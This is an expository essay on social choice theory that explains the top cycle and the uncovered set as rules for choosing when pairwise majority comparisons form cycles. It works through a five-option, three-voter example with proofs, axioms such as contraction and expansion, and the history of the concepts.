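# Axioms for the top cycle and the uncovered set: how to choose when pairwise comparisons run in cycles

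## The problem of choosing when every option loses to another

People often decide among several options by comparing them two at a time. A committee votes on pairs of proposals, a league sets its teams against each other, and someone looking for a flat compares the first with the second and the second with the third. If the results form a ranking, they can choose the option at the top. But the results can also form a cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and then every option may lose to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in majority voting in 1785. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, has since produced a family of rules for choosing when they occur.

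Two of the oldest rules for this problem are the top cycle and the uncovered set. The top cycle keeps the options that can reach every other option by some chain of wins. The uncovered set, in the simplest setting, keeps those that can reach every other option in at most two wins. Both rules return a set of acceptable options and leave any final choice to another method. The case for each rests on axioms, which are general conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy, and on theorems about which rules satisfy them.

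### A vote with no unbeaten option

Suppose three voters rank five options, from best to worst, as follows.

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d, e
- Voter 2: d, a, b, c, e
- Voter 3: c, d, a, b, e

Five options make ten pairs, and a majority decides each pair. Take a and d. Voter 1 prefers a, the other two prefer d, and so d beats a by two votes to one. The same count for the other nine pairs gives this record:

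| Option | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b (3–0), c (2–1), e (3–0) | d (1–2) |
| b | c (2–1), e (3–0) | a (0–3), d (1–2) |
| c | d (2–1), e (3–0) | a (1–2), b (1–2) |
| d | a (2–1), b (2–1), e (3–0) | c (1–2) |
| e | nothing | a, b, c, d (0–3 each) |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so every option loses to some other. Although each voter ranks the options consistently, the majority comparisons do not form a consistent ranking. The first four options come from an example by Peter Fishburn that Moulin uses in *Choosing from a Tournament* (1986). Option e is an addition that every voter ranks last, so a sensible rule should easily exclude it.

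If every option on a finite list loses to another, there must be a cycle. Starting at any option and repeatedly moving to one that beats it eventually leads back to an option already visited, because the list is finite. Here, one such path goes from e to b, then a, d, c, and back to a. The longest cycle has four options: a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. Because a also beats c, the options a, c and d form a shorter cycle. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that when every pair has a winner, every cycle contains a cycle of three. Anyone checking such results for cycles therefore need only check the triples.

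One way to choose is to hold the votes one after another, with each winner meeting the next option, but the order then determines the outcome. If a meets b first, and the winner meets c, then d, then e, the final winner is d. If a instead meets d first, followed by c, b and e, then d beats a, c beats d, b beats c, and b beats e. Option b wins, although all three voters prefer a to b. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has a good deal of power over the result, and the votes give no reason to prefer one agenda to another.

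### The basic terms

A *dominance relation* records which option beats which in pairwise comparison. It may contain cycles, ties or gaps. In the example, it consists of the ten wins in the table without the vote counts, so a's unanimous win over b counts the same as d's narrow win over a. In their survey *Tournament Solutions*, Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein take the dominance relation as given and ask what should replace the idea of a best option when the relation doesn't identify one.

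A *tournament* is a dominance relation in which, for every two distinct options, exactly one beats the other. Three voters with strict rankings cannot tie, so the example is a tournament. Most of the theory is simplest for tournaments.

A *menu* is the finite, non-empty set of options available in a given choice. The five options yield 31 possible menus. A *choice function* assigns to each menu M a non-empty subset C(M), the chosen or permitted options. "Chosen" is slightly misleading, since C(M) may have several members even when the agent can take only one. If a rule chooses a and d from a menu, it rules out neither.

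A *maximal* or undominated option is one that nothing on the menu beats. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option on the menu. In a tournament, which has no ties, every maximal option is a Condorcet winner, because an option that loses to nothing must beat everything else. The two can differ when ties are allowed. If two options tie with each other and beat all the rest, both are maximal but neither is a Condorcet winner. In the example, a is the Condorcet winner on the menu {a, b, c} and d is the Condorcet winner on {a, b, d}, but the full menu has none.

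*Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to choose the Condorcet winner, and nothing else, whenever there is one. In the example, only six menus lack a Condorcet winner, those that contain c, d and at least one of a and b: {a, c, d}, {b, c, d}, {a, b, c, d}, and the same three with e added. Condorcet consistency fixes the choice from the other 25 menus, so Condorcet-consistent rules can disagree only on these six.

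Two further axioms limit the information a rule may use. *Neutrality* means that relabelling the options relabels the choice in the same way, so no option gets special treatment for being the status quo or coming first in the alphabet. *Independence* means that the choice from a menu depends only on comparisons between options on that menu. For example, the choice from {a, c, d} cannot depend on how a, c or d compares with b.

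Together these two axioms settle the choice from a cycle of three, by an argument that Moulin uses as a step in a longer proof. On {a, c, d}, a beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If we rename a as c, c as d and d as a, the list of wins stays the same. By neutrality the choice must also stay the same, so if it contains one of the three it contains them all, and since it cannot be empty, it is the whole menu. The argument needs independence because b beats c but loses to a and d, so a rule that could use those comparisons could distinguish between the three even when b was not available.

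The argument does not work for {a, b, c, d}. There a and d have two wins each, b and c have one each, and no renaming of the options preserves the pattern of wins, so neutrality and independence alone would allow any non-empty choice. The top cycle and the uncovered set differ on this menu only in that the top cycle includes b.

### Where cyclic comparisons come from

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that for every tournament there is a set of voters, each with an ordinary ranking, whose majorities produce exactly that tournament. A theory of choosing by majority therefore cannot rule out any pattern as impossible, at least when the number of voters is not fixed.

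McGarvey's construction uses two voters for each pair of options, or n(n − 1) voters for n options. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, recall later work showing that the number of voters sufficient for every tournament grows only in proportion to n/log n. Three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven options, but not every one on eight. For five voters, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, showed that the smallest tournament they cannot produce has between 13 and 22 options. The example has five options and three voters, so its voters could produce any tournament on those options.

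McGarvey's theorem shows that cycles can occur, but not how often they do. They seem to be rare in large public elections. Among 189 ranked-ballot elections held in the United States between 2004 and 2022, only one had a cycle, the 2021 contest for a Minneapolis city council seat, and its margins were thin. Cycles are more likely when small groups choose among many options.

The definitions don't require voters, though. In sport, the dominance relation records who has beaten whom. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) searched the head-to-head records of NBA basketball teams for cycles of three and removed them until none remained. For the 2023–24 season, this picked out 12 of the league's 30 teams. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) counted similar cycles among tennis players. In its test set, 58.2% of matches were between players who had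 never met before, so many pairs have no prior result and the relation is not a tournament. Luck also affects sporting results in a way that it doesn't affect a count of ballots, so a cycle among teams that have met only a few times is weaker evidence of a lasting pattern.

One person's preferences can have the same structure. Suppose a to e are five flats, and three criteria (rent, size and distance from work) replace the three voters. Someone who prefers whichever of two flats does better on more criteria will reproduce every pairwise result in the table above. Whether people have such preferences is an empirical question, and May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used experiments as well as theory to argue that they often do. May was criticising utility theory, which requires preferences to be transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z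 must prefer x to z), and argued that it fails even as an approximation in many economic situations. Moral reasons may also form cycles. Teruji Thomas, writing on the ethics of creating people, likens the strength of an agent's reasons for choosing one act over another to the size of a majority for one option over another, and borrows a voting rule to deal with the cycles.

The problem also arises in a game where two players each name an option at the same time, and the player whose option beats the other's wins. With the five options of the example, this is a larger version of rock-paper-scissors, because the opponent can beat any option a player is certain to name. A player who picks a, c or d at random, with probability 1/3 each, at least breaks even on average.

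### Smallest rules and largest rules

Rule C is *more permissive*, or *coarser*, than rule D if, from every menu, C chooses everything D chooses, and sometimes more. D is then *finer*, or a *refinement* of C. If one rule chooses only a from {a, b, c, d} and another chooses only d, neither is finer than the other. In theorems, the smallest rule of a class is the finest, and the largest is the most permissive.

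Theorems of both sorts are common in this field, and they sound alike but have opposite implications. The top cycle appears in one theorem of each sort.

The first axiom, which Moulin calls Condorcet transitivity, requires a rule that chooses an option to choose every option that beats it as well. On the full menu, a rule that chooses a must therefore choose d, which beats a, then c, which beats d, and then b, which beats c. Starting from b, c or d leads to the same four options, and starting from e brings in all five. The axiom therefore leaves exactly two possible choices, {a, b, c, d} and the whole menu. The smaller of them is the top cycle. Moulin proves, crediting Thomas Schwartz, that the top cycle is the smallest rule satisfying Condorcet transitivity on any tournament. Anyone who accepts the axiom must permit at least a, b, c and d, but the axiom also allows e.

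Suppose the menu splits into an upper and a lower part, and everything in the upper part beats everything in the lower. Smith's consistency then requires the rule to choose nothing from the lower part. In the example, the only such lower part is {e}, so the axiom forbids e and allows any non-empty selection from the other four options. There are 15 such selections, including b by itself. The largest is again {a, b, c, d}, and in general the top cycle is the largest rule satisfying Smith's consistency. This time the theorem sets an upper bound on what may be chosen, so it gives no reason to permit b.

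As the axioms stand, Condorcet transitivity does not imply Smith's consistency, although Moulin describes Smith's consistency as the weaker of the two. The rule that always chooses the whole menu satisfies Condorcet transitivity, since it never leaves out an option that beats a chosen one, but it violates Smith's consistency whenever the menu contains an option like e. A rule that satisfies both axioms must choose exactly the top cycle.

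Condorcet transitivity yields a smallest rule because it still holds when two rules are narrowed to the choices they share, while Smith's consistency yields a largest rule because it still holds when their choices are pooled. Take two rules that satisfy Condorcet transitivity, and form a third that chooses only what both choose. If the third rule chooses x, both original rules choose x and therefore whatever beats x, so the third does too. In a tournament the overlap is never empty, because if each rule chose something that the other rejected, those two options would have to beat each other. Repeated narrowing therefore leads to a smallest rule. For Smith's consistency, if neither rule chooses anything from a lower part, the pooled rule doesn't either, so repeated pooling leads to a largest rule. An axiom need not have both. Condorcet consistency has a largest rule, which chooses the Condorcet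 winner if there is one and the whole menu otherwise. It has no smallest rule, because when {a, b, c, d} has no Condorcet winner, one Condorcet-consistent rule may choose only a and another only d, leaving no choice in common.

Recommending a rule because it is the smallest one satisfying certain axioms requires the further premise that a rule should permit as little as its axioms allow, while recommending the largest such rule requires the opposite premise, that a rule should exclude an option only when an axiom demands it. Brandt and colleagues observe that many characterisations of rules for tournaments rely only on axioms that demand inclusion, together with a requirement that the rule be as small as possible. The rule that chooses every option trivially satisfies axioms of that kind, so a reader who does not accept the smallness requirement has been given no reason to exclude anything.

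The uncovered set also has a lower and an upper bound. Moulin's main theorem gives the lower bound. Any rule that satisfies neutrality, independence, Condorcet consistency and expansion (an option chosen from each of two menus is chosen from their union) must choose every option in the uncovered set. An upper bound comes from a result that Brandt and colleagues attribute to Felix Brandt and Christian Geist. Among rules that use only the dominance relation and treat options neutrally, the uncovered set is the most permissive one that never chooses an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. In the example, this condition rules out b, which all three voters rank below a.

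## The top cycle and the uncovered set defined

Each rule has several equivalent definitions, and some properties are easier to prove from one definition than from another. The definitions and proofs below assume a tournament.

### Three definitions of the top cycle

The first definition, already given, is that the top cycle consists of the options that reach every other option. An option x *reaches* y if a chain of wins leads from x to y, and a direct win counts as a chain of length one.

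The second definition uses the *transitive closure* of the dominance relation. The closure places x above y whenever x reaches y. Two options on the same cycle are therefore above each other, so an option is maximal if it reaches every option that reaches it. The top cycle is the set of these maximal options, which is how Brandt and Lederer describe it in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*.

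For the third, a non-empty set of options is *dominating* if each of its members beats everything outside it. The whole menu is dominating because nothing lies outside it. The top cycle is the smallest dominating set.

The third definition agrees with the first. Of any two dominating sets, one contains the other. Otherwise each would have a member missing from the other, and those two members would have to beat each other. The dominating sets on a finite menu are therefore nested, so there is a smallest one, B. No option outside B can reach an option inside it, because nothing outside B beats anything inside. Take any x in B, and collect x and everything it reaches. If any options were left over, they would beat everything in the collection, since x would otherwise reach them too. They would then form a dominating set without x, which is impossible because every dominating set contains B,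 so x must reach everything.

The second definition follows. An option that reaches everything is maximal in the closure. If an option fails to reach some y, it must lose to y, so y reaches it and it isn't maximal.

If the top cycle has more than one member, a single cycle of wins runs through all of them, which explains the name. Moulin proves this by taking the longest cycle inside the top cycle and supposing that it omits some option. An omitted option that beat some members of the cycle and lost to others would fit between two neighbours and make the cycle longer. So each omitted option either beats every member of the cycle or loses to every member. Both kinds must exist, and some option of the losing kind must beat one of the winning kind, or else a smaller part of the top cycle would be dominating. But then adding these two options would make the cycle longer, which is a contradiction.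 Since a cycle in a tournament needs at least three options, the top cycle never has exactly two members.

The top cycle is also exactly the set of options that can win under some agenda when votes take place one after another and each voter votes according to their preferences. Miller (2015) notes in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that a chain of wins runs from each member of the top cycle through every option on the menu. Holding the votes in the reverse order of that chain makes the member win. For b the chain is b, c, d, a, e, so e meets a first and the last vote is between c and b. An option outside the top cycle can't win under any such agenda, because it loses as soon as it meets a member.

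### The layers of a tournament

Removing the top cycle leaves a smaller tournament with its own top cycle. Repeating the removal divides the menu into layers. Each option beats everything in lower layers and reaches everything in its own, so no cycle runs across two layers. The example has two layers, {a, b, c, d} and {e}. In a tournament without cycles, each layer contains one option, and the order of the layers is the ranking.

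Each dominating set consists of one or more layers, counted down from the top. Any split of the kind used in Smith's consistency therefore falls between two layers. For that axiom, *bottom layer* means everything below the split, even if that includes several of the layers just described.

Win counts are enough to find the top cycle. As Brandt and colleagues observe, each of its members has more wins than any option outside it. If k options out of n form a dominating set, they have k(n − k) wins against the rest and k(k − 1)/2 among themselves. So one can list the options from most wins to fewest and stop at the first k where the running total of wins equals k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2. In the example, a and d have three wins each, b and c have two each, and e has none. The running totals are 3, 6, 8 and 10, and the required totals are 4, 7, 9 and 10. They first match at k = 4, so the top cycle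 is {a, b, c, d}.

### Covering and the two-step principle

Option b is in the top cycle only because a chain of three wins leads from it to a. But a beats b, and a also beats c and e, the only options that b beats. It is hard to find anything in the record that supports recommending b over a.

In a tournament, x *covers* y if x beats y and also beats everything y beats. The uncovered set consists of the options that nothing covers. In a tournament, the second condition implies the first, because if y beat x, then x would have to beat itself. Miller's *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation* (2006) lists eight conditions that are equivalent when there are no ties. One of them is that everything that beats x also beats y.

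Unlike the dominance relation, covering never runs in a cycle. If x covers y and y covers z, then x beats everything y beats, including z and everything z beats, so x covers z. Two options can't cover each other, because an option has more wins than any option it covers. A finite menu therefore always has an uncovered option, and each covered option is covered by an uncovered one. An option with the most wins is uncovered.

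Both rules thus replace a relation that may be cyclic with a transitive one. The transitive closure does this by adding comparisons, and covering does it by deleting them. In the example, the closure expands the ten wins to 16 comparisons between different options, because each of a, b, c and d stands above the other three and above e. Covering keeps only five of the ten wins: a over b, and each of a, b, c and d over e. The uncovered set is therefore {a, c, d}.

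An option is uncovered exactly when it reaches every other option through a chain of at most two wins (the *two-step principle*).

The proof starts from the definition that an option y covers an option x when y beats x and also beats everything x beats. In a tournament, the second condition means that no option beaten by x beats y. So y covers x exactly when x can't reach y in one win, by beating y, or in two, by beating some z that beats y. An option is therefore uncovered exactly when it can reach every other option in at most two wins.

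Option a loses only to d, but it beats c, which beats d. Option c reaches both a and b through d, and d reaches c through a. Option b fails the test because it needs three wins to reach a. Brandt and colleagues mention that graph theorists call the options that pass the *kings* of the tournament.

The principle also leads to a simple calculation, which Moulin describes. It starts with a matrix that has a 1 where the row option beats the column option, 1s on the diagonal, and 0s elsewhere. The uncovered options are those whose rows in the square of this matrix contain no zeros. With the columns in the order a, b, c, d, e, the example gives the following.

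| Option | Row of the win matrix | Row of its square |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 2 3 1 4 |
| b | 0 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 2 1 3 |
| c | 0 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 2 3 |
| d | 1 1 0 1 1 | 2 3 2 1 4 |
| e | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 |

Each entry in the squared matrix counts the ways to get from the row option to the column option in two moves, and the ones on the diagonal of the original matrix allow a move to stay in place. A zero means that no chain of one or two wins leads from the row option to the column option. The zero at the start of b's row shows that b can't reach a in one or two wins. The rows for a, c and d have no zeros.

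Multiplying by the win matrix once more allows three moves, and b's zero disappears. On a menu of n options, no chain needs more than n − 1 wins, so the same test applied to the (n − 1)th power gives the top cycle, though faster methods exist. Suksompong (2024), in *Tournaments in COMSOC*, gives a running time proportional to n², the size of the input, for the top cycle, and about n^2.37 for the uncovered set with fast matrix multiplication. Both are practical for large menus.

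### Options that every voter ranks below another

An option is *Pareto-dominated* if there is another available option that every voter prefers to it. In the example, a Pareto-dominates b, but the top cycle still includes b. Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* calls this kind of result paradoxical. It can happen because the top cycle only requires a chain of majority preferences from b to a, and each majority can consist of different voters. Two of the three voters prefer b to c, two prefer c to d, and two prefer d to a, although none prefers b to a.

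The uncovered set never includes a Pareto-dominated option. Suppose every voter prefers x to y, so x beats y. If y beats some option z, then a majority ranks y above z. Each voter in that majority also ranks x above y, and therefore x above z, so x beats z. Since x beats y and every option that y beats, x covers y. The argument requires each voter's ranking to be transitive, but it holds for any number of voters or options.

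The converse fails, since an option can cover another without being unanimously preferred to it. With 20 voters, McGarvey's construction produces each of the ten results among the same five options by 11 votes to 9. Nine voters therefore prefer b to a, and no option is Pareto-dominated. The uncovered set is still {a, c, d}, but Pareto dominance gives no reason to exclude b here.

But a rule that uses only the dominance relation must treat these 20 voters and the original three alike, so if it chooses b for one group it must choose b for the other, where everyone prefers a. The same problem arises on every menu, because *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* shows that any pattern of majorities can come from voters for whom the uncovered options are exactly the ones that nothing Pareto-dominates. So if such a rule chooses a covered option, that option is Pareto-dominated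 for some electorate with the same majorities. This explains the upper bound on permissiveness given earlier. Someone who knows the full rankings can check for unanimous preferences directly and doesn't need to exclude every covered option. The argument also doesn't apply where the results don't come from rankings, as in a sports league.

### How far the two rules can differ

The uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle, because its members reach every other option in at most two wins and the top cycle allows any number. Moulin describes a family of tournaments that shows how much smaller the uncovered set can be. The options are numbered from 1 to n, with n at least 4, and each option beats all those with higher numbers, except that n beats 1. That exception creates the cycle 1, 2, ..., n and back to 1, so the top cycle contains the whole menu. The uncovered set is only {1, 2, n},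 because option 2 covers every option from 3 to n − 1. With 100 options, the uncovered set excludes 97 that the top cycle includes.

The same example may raise doubts about the uncovered set. With n = 100, option 3 has 97 wins and option 100 has only one, yet the rule excludes option 3 and keeps option 100. A league that valued consistent results would presumably rank option 3 above option 100. But option 100's only win is over option 1, which beats everything else, so option 100 reaches every other option in at most two steps, while option 3 needs at least three to reach option 2. Covering compares options opponent by opponent. The rule excludes option 3 because it never does better than option 2 against any opponent, and keeps option 100 because no option that beats it also beats option 1.

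When there is a Condorcet winner, no other option reaches it, so both rules choose it alone. Each rule chooses a single option only in this case. If the top cycle is {x}, then x beats every other option by the third definition. If the uncovered set is {x}, then x covers every other option, because every covered option is covered by some uncovered one, and so x beats them all.

Without ties or a Condorcet winner, the uncovered set has at least three members, and none of them beats all the other members. Suppose a member x did. Some options beat x, and they must all be covered, because x beats every other uncovered option. Some option z among them is uncovered when only they are compared, so z reaches the rest of that group in at most two wins. It also beats x, which beats everything outside the group. So z reaches the whole menu in at most two wins and is uncovered, a contradiction. An uncovered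 set of one or two would always have a member that beats any others, so those sizes are impossible. Ties make a set of two possible, and many cases had one in the simulations of *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026), where majorities compare complete assignments and can tie.

Moulin shows that every tournament with at least three options and no Condorcet winner is the uncovered set of some larger tournament. The proof adds a copy of each option. The copies beat each other as the originals do, each copy beats its own original, and each original beats all the other copies. Applying this to the running example produces a tournament of ten options whose uncovered set is {a, b, c, d, e}. Even e, which loses to the other four originals, is uncovered, because it beats the copy of each one, and that copy beats its original. So the members of an uncovered set, unlike those of a top cycle, need not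 form a cycle. Applying the rule again to these five options alone would remove b and e.

### Who introduced the rules

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good, in *A Note on Condorcet Sets*, defined the top cycle as a minimal set that beats everything outside it, and called it the Condorcet set. Good credits C. J. Goetz with informally suggesting a similar definition without the word "minimal". Since a menu can have several such sets if they need not be minimal, Good tried also requiring each member to lose to another member, and then to beat another member as well. Minimality guarantees a unique set, but small examples showed that these two conditions do not.

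Good's proof that a minimal set always exists contains a slip. It shrinks the menu by repeatedly removing an option that beats nothing still present. But if the menu consists of two cycles of three, and every option in one beats every option in the other, then every option beats something and none can be removed. Good had used this same tournament to show that the earlier conditions were too weak. The result is still correct, because it follows from the fact that dominating sets are nested.

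The top cycle later acquired other names. Many writers on voting call it the Smith set, after Smith, who introduced Smith's consistency in 1973. Thomas Schwartz called it GETCHA in a 1986 book. Brandt and colleagues also record the name "weak closure maximality", which refers to the second definition.

Writers usually credit the uncovered set to Peter Fishburn and Nicholas Miller. Moulin dates their independent proposals to 1977, while other authors cite Miller's fuller treatment of 1980. According to *Split Cycle* (2020), Fishburn's definition allowed for ties and Miller's applied only to tournaments. Duggan's *Uncovered Sets* (2011) traces the covering relation back further, to Gillies's 1959 work on cooperative games, in which groups of players can act together and share the gains.

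Miller had also meant to handle ties in a footnote to the 1980 paper, but a typographical error changed the definition. The 1983 correction appeared without its set-inclusion symbols. Partly because of such errors, the literature contains several covering relations under overlapping names. They give different results when ties are possible, but Duggan points out that they all coincide on tournaments.

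## Consistency between choices from different menus

The top cycle and the uncovered set are defined for one menu at a time, but a rule has to choose from every menu. Much of the argument about these two rules concerns whether their choices from different menus are consistent. If a committee would accept c from a menu of four options, must it still accept c when one of the others is removed? Economists first asked such questions about individual consumers, and their answers show which kinds of consistency a rule has to give up when comparisons run in cycles.

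### What a choice reveals

A *revealed preference* is a preference inferred from choices. On the usual definition, a chooser reveals x to be at least as good as y by choosing x from some menu that also contains y. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 in a theory of consumer demand. Arrow, Sen and others later moved it to the abstract setting used here, where a menu can be any finite set of options, as Bossert and Suzumura (2007) describe in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*.

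A choice from one menu implies something about a choice from another only if some assumption connects them. The standard assumption is that the chooser has a single preference relation and chooses from each menu the options to which nothing on the menu is preferred. A choice function like this is *rationalizable*. If a chooser with a rationalizable choice function chooses c from {a, b, c, d}, then they don't prefer a, b or d to c, so they must also choose c from {a, c}.

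The uncovered set does not follow this pattern in the running example. It chooses c from {a, b, c, d}, which reveals c to be at least as good as a, but from {a, c} it chooses only a.

### Contraction and three kinds of expansion

In *Local Rationalizability and Choice Consistency*, Dong (2021) explains the main conditions with a buyer, Carl, who chooses among an Audi, a BMW, a Citroën and a Dacia. In the formulas below, A and B are menus, B ⊆ A means that every option in B is also in A, A ∩ B contains the options in both menus, and A ∪ B contains the options in at least one of them.

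*Contraction* requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Suppose Carl is choosing among a BMW, a Citroën and a Dacia, and finds the BMW and the Dacia equally acceptable. If the Dacia is sold before he decides, he should still find the BMW acceptable when choosing between it and the Citroën. Formally, if B ⊆ A, then C(A) ∩ B ⊆ C(B).

*Expansion* requires an option chosen from each of two menus, A and B, to be chosen from their union: C(A) ∩ C(B) ⊆ C(A ∪ B). If Carl chooses the Audi when the alternative is the BMW, and again when the alternative is the Citroën, he should choose it when all three are available.

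Under the *Aizerman condition*, removing unchosen options never adds an option to the choice. Suppose Carl would choose the BMW over the Citroën. If the Dacia is added and he doesn't choose it, he should still choose the BMW. Formally, if C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then C(B) ⊆ C(A).

*Strong expansion* has a weaker premise, so it demands more. Carl again chooses the BMW from the BMW and the Citroën. When the Dacia is added, he accepts at least one of the original two cars, and perhaps the Dacia too. Strong expansion then requires him to accept the BMW. Formally, if B ⊆ A and C(A) contains anything in B, then C(B) ⊆ C(A). Dong finds contraction and expansion intuitive but concedes that the reasoning for the other two axioms is more far-fetched.

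Strong expansion implies both of the weaker expansion conditions. To prove expansion, suppose a rule chooses x from A and also from B. It must choose some option y from A ∪ B, and y lies in A or in B. If y lies in A, then by strong expansion everything chosen from A, including x, is also chosen from A ∪ B. The same reasoning applies if y lies in B. For the Aizerman condition, if everything chosen from A lies in B, then C(A) contains something in B, so strong expansion applies.

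Neither of the two weaker conditions implies the other. Someone who accepts both options from every pair, but rejects x when y and z are both available, satisfies Aizerman and violates expansion. An example that satisfies expansion and violates Aizerman appears below.

### When choosing means maximising

Sen proved in 1971 that a choice function satisfies contraction and expansion exactly when it is rationalizable, meaning that its choices from every menu maximise a single preference relation.

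To prove this, suppose first that a choice function maximises a fixed relation. An option that is unbeaten on a menu is also unbeaten on any smaller menu that contains it, which gives contraction. An option that is unbeaten on both of two menus is unbeaten on their union, which gives expansion. For the converse, suppose both conditions hold, and define the chooser as preferring x to y if the choice from {x, y} is x alone. If the choice from a menu includes x, then by contraction so does the choice from every pair {x, y} on that menu, so the chooser prefers nothing on the menu to x. If instead we start from the fact that the chooser prefers nothing on the menu to x, the choice from each such pair includes x, and by repeated use of expansion so does the choice from the whole menu.

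Such a preference must be *acyclic*, meaning that strict preferences never run in a cycle. Otherwise, every option on the cycle would lose to another, leaving the chooser with nothing to choose. This requirement is weak enough to allow someone to prefer x to y and y to z but have no preference between x and z. This person chooses only x from all three options but accepts both x and z when y is absent, so removing an unchosen option adds z to the choice. These choices satisfy expansion but violate Aizerman.

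Schwartz showed in 1976 that adding the Aizerman condition to contraction and expansion excludes such cases. The three conditions all hold exactly when the choice function maximises a *quasi-transitive* relation, one whose strict preferences are transitive. Indifference need not be transitive. Suppose three otherwise identical flats cost €800, €820 and €840 a month, and a tenant ignores any difference below €30. The tenant accepts either the €820 or the €840 flat when only those two are available, but accepts only the €800 or the €820 flat when all three are. This breaks strong expansion, because the €820 flat remains acceptable and the €840 flat does not.

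A choice function satisfies both contraction and strong expansion exactly when it maximises a *transitive* relation, meaning that it chooses the highest available options in a ranking that may contain ties. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) credits this theorem to Arrow in 1959 and Bordes in 1976. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which says that when options are removed from a menu but some of the chosen ones remain, the new choice is exactly those that remain.

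Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, notes that contraction and strong expansion are equivalent when every menu has exactly one chosen option. If the single option chosen from the larger menu also lies in the smaller one, either condition requires it to be the choice there too. A rule that satisfies only one of the two conditions must therefore choose several options from some menus.

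### A cycle of three rules out contraction

Moulin proves that no rule for tournaments with at least three options satisfies Condorcet consistency, independence and contraction together. The conflict arises on a menu {a, c, d} where a beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If the rule chose a, contraction would require it to choose a from {a, d} as well. But d is the Condorcet winner on {a, d}, so the rule must choose d alone. In the same way, {a, c} rules out c and {c, d} rules out d. The rule therefore cannot choose anything from {a, c, d}, although every choice must be non-empty.

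The proof applies Condorcet consistency to pairs and does not use independence. Moulin states Condorcet consistency only for the full set of options and includes independence to extend it to smaller menus, but independence cannot do this. A counterexample is the rule that chooses every option from every smaller menu and, from the full set, chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and every option otherwise. This rule satisfies all three conditions as stated. The theorem holds if Condorcet consistency applies to every menu, as it does in the earlier definition.

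If a Condorcet-consistent rule chooses several options from {a, c, d}, keeping only some of them doesn't make it satisfy contraction. The rule chooses only one option from each pair, so the narrowed rule must choose that option too, and the same contradiction follows.

The failure of contraction matters for committees that work through subcommittees. A rule is *path independent* if splitting a menu in two, making a shortlist from each part and choosing from the combined shortlists always gives the same result as choosing directly. Aizerman and Malishevski proved that path independence is equivalent to contraction plus the Aizerman condition, as Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) note in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*. Condorcet-consistent rules fail contraction, so none of them is path independent. For example, the top cycle chooses all three options directly from {a, c, d}, but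 if one first makes a shortlist from {a, c}, c is eliminated and d then beats a, leaving only d.

### From Arrow's theorem to the case against contraction

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings into choices. In the version for choice functions that Brandt and Harrenstein give, no such rule for at least three options and two voters satisfies four conditions:

- if every voter prefers one of two options, the rule doesn't choose the other from that pair
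- the choice depends only on the voters' preferences among the available options
- no single voter can always keep a preferred option in the choice from a pair
- the choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference

With three voters who have strict rankings, majority voting on pairs meets the first three conditions, so it must violate the last. The cycle of three shows that the conflict is with the contraction half of the weak axiom. Moulin's result is sharper than Arrow's in this respect, since it doesn't assume strong expansion. But it does assume that the dominance relation settles every choice between two options, while Arrow's theorem also covers rules that decide pairs in other ways.

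Weakening the last condition to rationalizability doesn't remove the problem. Brandt and Harrenstein cite a theorem from Austen-Smith and Banks that when there are more options than voters, no rule can at once be rationalizable, treat options neutrally, respect unanimous preferences and deny every voter the power described in the third condition. The theorem applies to the example, which has five options and three voters.

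The rule that chooses every option that isn't Pareto-dominated does satisfy contraction, along with expansion and the Aizerman condition, because it maximises a transitive relation, "every voter prefers x to y". But it chooses both options from {a, d}, although two of the three voters prefer d, because the third disagrees. In any pair, a single voter can keep an option among those chosen even if everyone else prefers the other. With many voters who disagree, such a rule would exclude very little.

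Sen concluded in the 1970s that contraction was mainly responsible for these impossibilities. Brandt and Harrenstein report that even much weaker forms of contraction lead to impossibilities similar to Arrow's, whereas attractive rules satisfy expansion. The uncovered set is one such rule, and the top cycle satisfies even strong expansion.

Still, the expansion conditions may look harmless partly because they are easy to satisfy. In a tournament, Condorcet consistency makes a rule choose a single option from each pair. Contraction then limits what the rule may choose from larger menus, while expansion can only require it to choose more. For example, strong expansion is satisfied by a rule that chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise the whole menu, even though this rule excludes nothing when there is no Condorcet winner. Whether expansion is harmless also depends on what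 the rule takes as input. Suppose voters submit whole choice functions, and whether the group accepts an option on a menu depends only on which voters accept it there. Then expansion alone leads almost to dictatorship, while some quota rules are possible without it.

### Contraction as a demand of rationality

Contraction has a strong intuitive defence. If a chooser accepts x from a large menu but rejects it from a smaller one, the natural explanation is that something on the smaller menu is better. But that option was also on the larger menu, where it apparently gave no reason to reject x. Brandt and Harrenstein describe a diner who picks apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. Most people would doubt that the diner had a settled view about pie and brownies.

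In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) rejects this way of testing rationality, arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a modest guest never takes the largest piece of cake. Offered three pieces, the guest takes the middle-sized one. If the largest is removed, the middle-sized piece becomes the largest, so the guest takes the smallest. These two choices violate contraction, but the guest has a good reason for making them.

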